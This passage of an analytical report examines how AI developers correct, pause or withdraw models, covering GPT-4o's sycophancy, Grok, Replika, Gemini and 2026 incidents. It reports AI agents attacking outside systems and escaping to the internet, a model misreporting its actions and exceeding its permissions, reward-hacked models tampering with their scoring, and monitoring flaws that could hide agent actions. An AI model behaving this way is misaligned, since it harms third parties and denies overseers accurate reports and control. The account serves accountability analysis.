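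The companies signed the Accord voluntarily. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor appointed by the government and no standard method of testing. A company that ignored an auditor's finding would break its commitment but would not violate any new law. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

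The signatories gave public trust as a reason. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they call the controls critical to a safe future, whether or not the law requires them, and accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology. A company that has promised audits loses more trust when a fault comes to light, but customers and legislators reassured by such promises may look less closely for faults.

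### Who inside a developer can stop a release

In most companies, the chief executive can stop a release and the board can replace the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. He returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The dispute concerned his leadership rather than a particular model, but it shows that a board may be unable to enforce its decisions when the employees it depends on oppose them.

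Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body meant to keep the company to its public purpose. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, by reviewers the Trust approves. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. These powers under the scaling policy give the Trust more information but do not let it halt a release. Anthropic's version log lists no review requested by the Trust.

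OpenAI's arrangements are more detailed because two state attorneys general negotiated them. In October 2025, the company reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit controls it and can appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed not to object to the reorganisation in return for undertakings.

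The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. In terms of the model, directors must count all of H and leave lost profits out of C. A director could argue that losing ground to a less careful rival would harm the mission, so competition can still affect the decision.

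The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board but may attend its meetings. The nonprofit also has a stake in the business, which was about 26%, worth $130 billion, at the time of the restructuring, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The mission-only rule therefore matters for the committee too, because a costly correction could reduce the value of the nonprofit's shares.

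In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested model delays, that its requests for information had held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain cites this testimony as evidence of compliance but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so it is unclear how far the committee could force a change to a model already in use.

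Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had any part in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed such evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had their own staff. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board.

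Unlike Anthropic's pledge, these undertakings give a public official a way to act. OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the attorney general's written consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI must also give notice before it materially changes the committee's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would file a lawsuit if she had to.

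A tenant who received the wrong deadline could write to an attorney general but could not enforce the agreement herself. The attorney general would have to decide whether to sue, and show that OpenAI had broken an undertaking. A harmful answer would not prove a breach on its own, because the mission-only rule governs what directors consider. Most of the evidence of what they considered is inside the company.

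## GPT-4o: rolled back, removed, restored and retired

Outsiders rarely learn how a developer decides whether to correct a model, but they know an unusual amount about GPT-4o because OpenAI published an account of its mistake, journalists interviewed OpenAI staff, and researchers collected thousands of posts by users who wanted the model back. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to a calculation in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI came under pressure first from users who found the model too flattering and later from users who wanted it back.

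OpenAI made the four decisions below and carried them out itself. Its announcements mention no order from a court or regulator.

| Date | OpenAI's decision | Who detected a problem | Pressure from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | Roll back an update to GPT-4o | Some of OpenAI's testers before release; users afterwards | Users complained of flattery |
| 7 August 2025 | Remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI, which wanted a simpler and less flattering product | None that OpenAI mentioned |
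| 8 August 2025 | Restore GPT-4o for paying users | Users who had lost it | Users protested, and some cancelled subscriptions |
| 29 January 2026, effective 13 February | Retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI officials, according to press reports | Users campaigned against it; families had begun to sue over earlier harm |

### The April update

OpenAI trained the update partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that score highly on several reward signals. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. In its longer post on the episode, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI said it had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

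A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

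The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model did well in automated tests too, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable A/B test and chose to launch.

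The rollout began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI edited the system prompt on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began the rollback on Monday.

In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the week of the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It did not mention the testers' warning, the favourable A/B test or the decision to launch anyway. Someone who read only that post could conclude that nobody had noticed a problem before release. In its second post, OpenAI admitted that it had received a warning and called its decision to launch "the wrong call". It also admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and that it had told users too little about the update.

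*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times investigation, describes the company's commercial goals, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. It reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate updates and tried a handful on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily.

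The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's managers had more than vague concerns to go on. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the launch as going ahead "despite recognized issues", which fits the employees' version better than OpenAI's.

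On either account, people inside the company detected the fault in time but could not stop the release. Users who complained afterwards could not compel a rollback either. They got one because OpenAI agreed with them, its reputation was suffering, and the previous version was ready to use. OpenAI has since promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, but it still decides whether a problem is serious enough.

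### The fault that remained

The rollback removed the April update but did not remove sycophancy from GPT-4o. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

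OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company's dated log of changes, lists only one further change to GPT-4o before August, an edit to the system instructions that helped the model create images on request. OpenAI may have made smaller changes without listing them, but the log shows no new version of GPT-4o that would have replaced GG.

Complaints are a poor way to detect flattery, because the people it affects most may welcome it. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into these messages, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not tell how common such cases were.

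The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases do not show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, or which version was responsible. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. That could also happen if people who were already struggling used ChatGPT more. Either way, frequent use is a doubtful sign that a product is doing people good.

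### Removal and return in August

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. It gave no notice period, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Once an account received GPT-5, its old models disappeared, and earlier conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing menu with software that chose a suitable model for each question.

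The change also made ChatGPT less sycophantic. In OpenAI's tests on a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's early measurements of real conversations, in which sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media later found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

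Many users felt the switch as a loss and filled Altman's Reddit question session with complaints. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that some stopped paying. Altman announced on 8 August that Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, would get GPT-4o back and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. On 12 August, OpenAI returned it to the standard menu for all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

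Some of the anger may have been about a temporary fault. The software that chose between GPT-5 models broke down for part of the launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", as Altman put it in an announcement reproduced by Willison (2025). OpenAI repaired the fault and restored GPT-4o at about the same time, so it is unclear from the protest how many people would have preferred GPT-4o to a working GPT-5.

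### What the protesters wanted

The best evidence on the August protest comes from *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Lai searched the social network X for English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all of them, developed ten categories, and independently marked which ones applied to each post. Their mean agreement score was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

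About 13% of the posts described practical dependence on GPT-4o, for instance in creative work that users had built around its behaviour. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with it, and 6.3% did both. Some users gave the model a name or mourned it as a friend. More than half of the posts fitted none of the ten categories, so the figures do not divide the movement into people who relied on the model for work and people who were attached to it.

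Lai also examined whether resentment at losing a choice went with demands for rights. She used lists of phrases to find posts that described the change as forced or imposed. Of the 31 she found, 52% also used the language of rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The sample is small, and Lai calls the result suggestive. The study covers only nine days on one network and people who used the protest's own hashtag, so it cannot show how many users were content with GPT-5 or relieved to be rid of GPT-4o.

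Japanese speakers also joined the protest. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and asked to be allowed to choose the earlier model again.

### Two readings of the restoration

On one reading, OpenAI made a mistake and listened when users pointed it out. It had given people no time to adapt their work or try alternatives. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas, and because they preferred the model's warmth. It said this feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that developers owe users at least several months to switch models, except where a model might cause catastrophic harm.

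On the other reading, OpenAI partly undid a correction at the request of people attached to the fault. The April update stayed withdrawn, but the model OpenAI restored was still more sycophantic than the other model on offer, in OpenAI's own tests. The people most likely to select it were those who had missed it, and some of them relied on it for emotional support. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that Altman wrote it was "heartbreaking" to hear some users say that nobody had ever supported them before.

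Each reading fits some users. Those who had built business routines around GPT-4o needed a few months to replace it, while those who regarded it as a companion wanted to keep it, and longer notice would only have postponed their loss. OpenAI could have offered everyone a fixed transition period, but it restored the model with no end date and only for paying users. Everyone on the free plan therefore still benefited from GPT-5's lower sycophancy. OpenAI has not published data on how those who went back to GPT-4o fared, so nobody can say how much harm the restoration did.

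Paying users had more influence because they could cancel. In the incentive model, their departures raised C, the cost to OpenAI of keeping the less sycophantic product. Restricting the restored model to subscribers also saved computing power, so the restriction does not prove that revenue was the motive. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report stronger evidence of commercial pressure, but it dates from October, too late to explain the restoration. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Times that the company paid attention to whether people returned because their return showed that ChatGPT was useful.

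OpenAI limited the restored model in September 2025, when it began to send some sensitive or emotional messages to other models even if the user had selected GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore no longer answered some of the messages for which its flattery was most dangerous. OpenAI had announced the change at the start of the month, but many users noticed only when the tone of the answers changed. Turley publicly confirmed the practice on 27 September. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

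### Retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users* cited Altman's earlier promise of plenty of notice. Altman had never said how much notice that meant, and users got 15 days. In May, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for one other model and 90 days' notice for another.

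OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because its newer models now had the warmth and settings that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The percentage understates demand, because most users could not choose the model. It was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat, according to the Wall Street Journal's reporting in To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*. If, for illustration, one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those able to select GPT-4o. Even OpenAI's figure could amount to hundreds of thousands of people, though it also means that the great majority of subscribers had moved on or never used the model.

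The Journal's sources gave another reason for the retirement. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. The company's announcement did not mention this. If the report is accurate, the retirement completed the correction that OpenAI had partly undone in August, but the company presented it as routine. Users who objected could not examine the evidence of harm or argue that a narrower measure would be enough.

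The distinction also matters because the mission-only rule in OpenAI's agreement with California applies to safety decisions but not to ordinary product decisions. The announcement does not mention the Safety and Security Committee or make clear which kind of decision this was.

Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Daily numbers peaked in February, around GPT-4o's retirement. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for access to GPT-4o, and only 1% for compensation or another remedy for losses. These shares are provisional. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked how reliably it identified users' reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, but not how reliably it identified their demands.

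An online petition to keep the model, started in April 2025, passed 20,000 signatures after the announcement. Some users tried to build substitutes, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI still retired the model from ChatGPT on schedule, but kept it available to software developers for a time.

Protest succeeded in August but failed in February, even though users posted more in February. By then, OpenAI had less to lose by refusing. Most subscribers had moved to newer models, so fewer were likely to cancel over GPT-4o, and the lawsuits had made it riskier to keep the model. Other things had also changed, including the quality of the alternatives, and a single case is not enough to establish which change was decisive. Users had no procedure in either month that could oblige OpenAI to answer them.

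After the retirement, the campaigners reduced their demands. More than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 28 February. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called on the company to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, which would have left OpenAI unable to withdraw that version. Failing that, the coalition wanted a public promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by 11 October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The petition then had 23,930 signatures.

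## Other reversals and pauses compared

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the people who objected were its users, many of whom paid for the service. Other faults have harmed people who never used the product, or were found before the public had access to the model. The table compares nine cases from 2023 to 2026. It leaves out the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, which a government ordered. The time to action runs from the earliest known sign of a fault to the first correction.

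| Case | Fault | Who raised it | Time to action | Lever | Who decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Unwanted sexual advances; no effective age check | Users, press, Italy's data protection authority | About 3 weeks from press reports; complaints were older | Removal of erotic role-play | Luka, the developer | Older accounts got it back in late March |
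| Gemini, February 2024 | Historically false images of people | Users, press | 21 days from launch | Withdrawal of one feature | Google | It returned after six months, first for subscribers |
| Grok, May 2025 | Off-topic claims about South Africa | Users, press | About a day | System prompt edit | xAI | xAI published its prompts |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Users, press | About 16 hours | Replies switched off, then code and prompt changes | xAI | xAI apologised |
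| Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised edits of photos of real people, including children | Users, researchers, press, regulators | About 16 days to a paywall, about 3 weeks to a wider block | Paywall, filters, blocks by country | X and xAI | Testers found gaps; British and EU investigations continued |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Agents attacked Hugging Face; a coming model had dangerous hacking skills | Hugging Face, OpenAI staff | Tool use: at once after the incident. Training: within about 5 weeks | Training pause | OpenAI | Training resumed; another agent got online in September |
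| Anthropic, August 2026 | Models entered real computer systems during tests | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure; a British government institute | At least 3 months from the earliest incident | Pause of tests and some training | Anthropic | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A research agent gained internet access | OpenAI's monitoring | About 2¾ hours | End of the run, then a wider pause | OpenAI | Training resumed on 1 October |
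| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Misleading reports of its actions; work beyond its permission | OpenAI's safety testers | Before release | Release cancelled | OpenAI | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

### Replika and Gemini

Luka, a San Francisco company, makes the companion chatbot Replika and sold erotic role-play with it as part of a subscription. By January 2023, some users were complaining that the chatbot made unwanted sexual advances. On 2 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile users. At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide.

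The Italian order cannot fully explain that decision. It applied only to Italy and concerned personal data, so it did not oblige Luka to change how the chatbot talked to adults elsewhere. Subscribers who regarded their chatbots as partners described the change as a bereavement, and volunteer moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted suicide-prevention contacts. After about seven weeks, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the January version. Newer users, who had never had the feature, did not get that choice. The Italian authority separately fined Luka €5 million in 2025 for breaching data protection law.

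Users were less attached to the feature Google withdrew, and the repair took longer. Google's chatbot Gemini began to generate images of people on 1 February 2024. Users soon shared implausible pictures of racially diverse American founding fathers and Second World War German soldiers. Google withdrew the feature on 22 February. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

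Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected the feature to return within a few weeks, but it came back at the end of August, first for paying subscribers. Google could switch it off quickly because the rest of Gemini did not depend on it, but the repair took about nine times as long as the fault had been public before the shutdown.

### Grok's public failures

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, which has the same owner, so its mistakes get an audience immediately. On 14 May 2025, it began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, reversed it, and promised stricter review of such edits. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI switched off its replies after about 16 hours and said that a software update had led the bot to echo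 extremist posts by users. The stricter review had targeted unauthorised edits, whereas the July update was xAI's own.

Both faults embarrassed the company in front of its customers and advertisers, and engineers could stop each with a small change. In the image-editing scandal of the following winter, by contrast, the victims were mostly people in other people's photographs, and the fault lay in a feature that many users wanted.

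Complaints began after Grok gained an image-editing button just before Christmas 2025, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users could apply it to any picture on X, and some used it to undress the people shown. Nolan (2026) reported that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

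The first restriction, on 9 January 2026, allowed only paying subscribers to generate or edit images with Grok on X. Bernama's *MUSK'S GROK CURBS AI IMAGE EDITING USAGE AFTER DEEPFAKES BACKLASH* (2026) reported that Ofcom, the British media regulator, had by then made what it called urgent contact with X. Subscribers have a name and payment details on file, which may deter some abuse and help the police trace the rest. But TechSpot (2026) pointed out that anyone could still generate images for free in the separate Grok app, which did not post them publicly.

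In the incentive model, the paywall was a correction that cost X little, because X kept the revenue from subscribers and fewer of the images appeared where journalists and advertisers would see them. The paywall did little to protect a woman whose colleague had a subscription or had downloaded the app.

Within a week, X announced that it was blocking all users, paying or not, from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*. It also blocked such requests by location, including in Britain, where creating these images without consent is a crime. On 14 January, Elon Musk invited people on X to try to break Grok's image moderation. TechSpot (2026) relayed tests by The Verge in which free accounts in Britain could still undress pictures of real women. Reuters also found that Grok produced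 sexualised images after users said the subjects did not consent, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Outsiders could test the announced correction because the product was public, and they found that the correction was incomplete.

### What regulators obtained from X and xAI

Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X in January under the Online Safety Act, a British law on illegal and harmful content. It did so partly to determine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). By mid-October, Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law. Before finding that X had, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond.

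During the investigation, Ofcom used its formal powers to demand information and found another fault. Some accounts without a verified age could still reach pornography on X, and X changed its service in response.

Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the Act only partly covers chatbots. It still talked to the developer, now called SpaceXAI, which restricted images of real people in revealing clothing. SpaceXAI later stopped British users from generating or viewing pornography in Grok and from having sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots. Ofcom says it will monitor the restrictions, but SpaceXAI introduced them after discussions rather than under an order, so their legal basis is weaker than their practical effect suggests.

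The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services each year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or closely enough related to belong in the assessments, and asks the Commission to say so. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

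EU legislators responded with a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on marketing or operating AI systems in the EU that digitally undress people without their consent. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. X made its main corrections in January, under threat of penalties that no regulator had yet imposed.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

A training pause stops the developer from making a model more capable, or exposing it to more risky tasks, while engineers work on its behaviour or on the computers that contain it. The pause itself does not repair the model.

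Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the runs one by one. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Besides the attack, OpenAI was responding to early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the critical level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

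OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, when its largest planned training run was still on hold. That run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Fortune (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety. OpenAI had already cut off its staff's access to one model in limited internal use, after failures that its tests had missed, as it described on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

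The correction was expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it watches. Meanwhile, 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that investors were disappointed by the company's growth. OpenAI's operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second.

The same article reports online commentators' concern that a laboratory could cite safety to explain a training run that was simply going badly, and that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Here, the attack on Hugging Face and the published changes to OpenAI's monitoring make the stated reason credible, but they do not show whether two weeks was long enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that what matters is having enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI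 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quoted her, added that market pressure would help determine how long such pauses last.

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent gained limited internet access during training. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run ended about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had set a stricter standard for the most serious alerts, requiring staff to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert was one of these, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

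OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, when reinforcement learning and internal use resumed, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways out to the internet, which the company says it closed before resuming.

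OpenAI kept launching products during the pause. Its release list shows GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. The company therefore gave up research time but could still earn money from models it had already trained.

Outsiders learned of the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had disclosed weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

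### Anthropic's pause

OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to look for similar incidents, which helped it detect a fault in its security tests that had gone unnoticed for months. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during these tests. The faulty test arrangements dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on 4 August.

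Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing outside security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks for a reward). Most of these environments had restarted by 31 August, but some were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) shows that the public first heard of the pause that day. Nobody outside the company could therefore have judged beforehand whether it was safe to resume.

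Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments were part of the cause. A model that earns rewards by cheating may learn to pursue its task by harmful means elsewhere. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, it attacked systems outside its permitted area and tampered with its own scoring. It misbehaved more than the same model did before this training, and more than several public Claude models did. The experiment supports pausing the use of such environments, although Anthropic says that they do not explain everything and its investigation of the July incidents was unfinished.

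In November, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from that month to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company's safety work was not far enough along. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop more capable ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) contrasts this wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends and attributes the difference to investor pressure. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that he proposed the longer period for legislation, which would bind competitors too. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, so shareholders who disliked the cost of the delay could sell.

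### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

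The fault was partly a side effect of an improvement. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and a more persistent model may also carry on when it should stop and ask. Jain described this as a trade-off.

Several outsiders were putting pressure on OpenAI at the time. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. Anthropic added pressure to release by launching a competing model on the day of the announcement. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports all three, but OpenAI gave its own test results as the reason. None of these outsiders had the power that week to decide whether OpenAI released the model.

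Cancelling a model's release is less disruptive than withdrawing a model in use, because no customer depends on it yet. OpenAI also had a partial substitute, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it launched the next day and advertised as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. It planned to train the shelved model further and base later versions on it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra fifty days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the earlier release to strengthen safeguards, but the improvements it lists for the new model concern office documents, efficiency and professional work. Outsiders would need results from the same honesty and permission tests on both versions to judge whether OpenAI had corrected the fault.

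### Whose complaints led to a correction

The developer made the final decision in all nine cases, but who raised the problem depended on who could see it. Users and journalists exposed the faults of Replika, Gemini and Grok because they could see what the products did. They could not have tested GPT-6.1 Astra or noticed an agent leaving its training environment. The public depends on the developer's staff and monitoring, evaluators with access, or a victim who notices the damage to find such faults.

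When a correction took away something users valued, paying users kept or regained more than others did. Replika's subscribers, like GPT-4o's, got the old behaviour back. Google restored images of people to subscribers first, and X at first exempted subscribers from its restriction. The companies had different reasons, including the cost of computing and the ability to identify abusers.

The influence of staff is harder to measure. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI around the time of the August pause, and many Anthropic employees signed a letter calling for coordinated pacing. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November, employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. Neither company has shown that an employee's objection changed a particular decision.

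People who are not customers have no subscription to cancel, so they have to get attention in another way. Hugging Face had engineers who could detect an intrusion and a public platform on which to report it. Many other organisations learned of unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents only when OpenAI told them, and by October it had told more than 100. A child whose photograph someone had altered had none of these advantages and might never see the image.

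Researchers, journalists and regulators took up the cause of people like her, and X eventually restricted its paying users to protect those people. Harm to outsiders can therefore lead to a correction even when customers oppose it. That seems to have happened here after the images became a scandal for X and several governments threatened to act. Similar harm to a few hundred people in a private app might have caused neither a scandal nor threats from governments.

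### Corrections that leave no record

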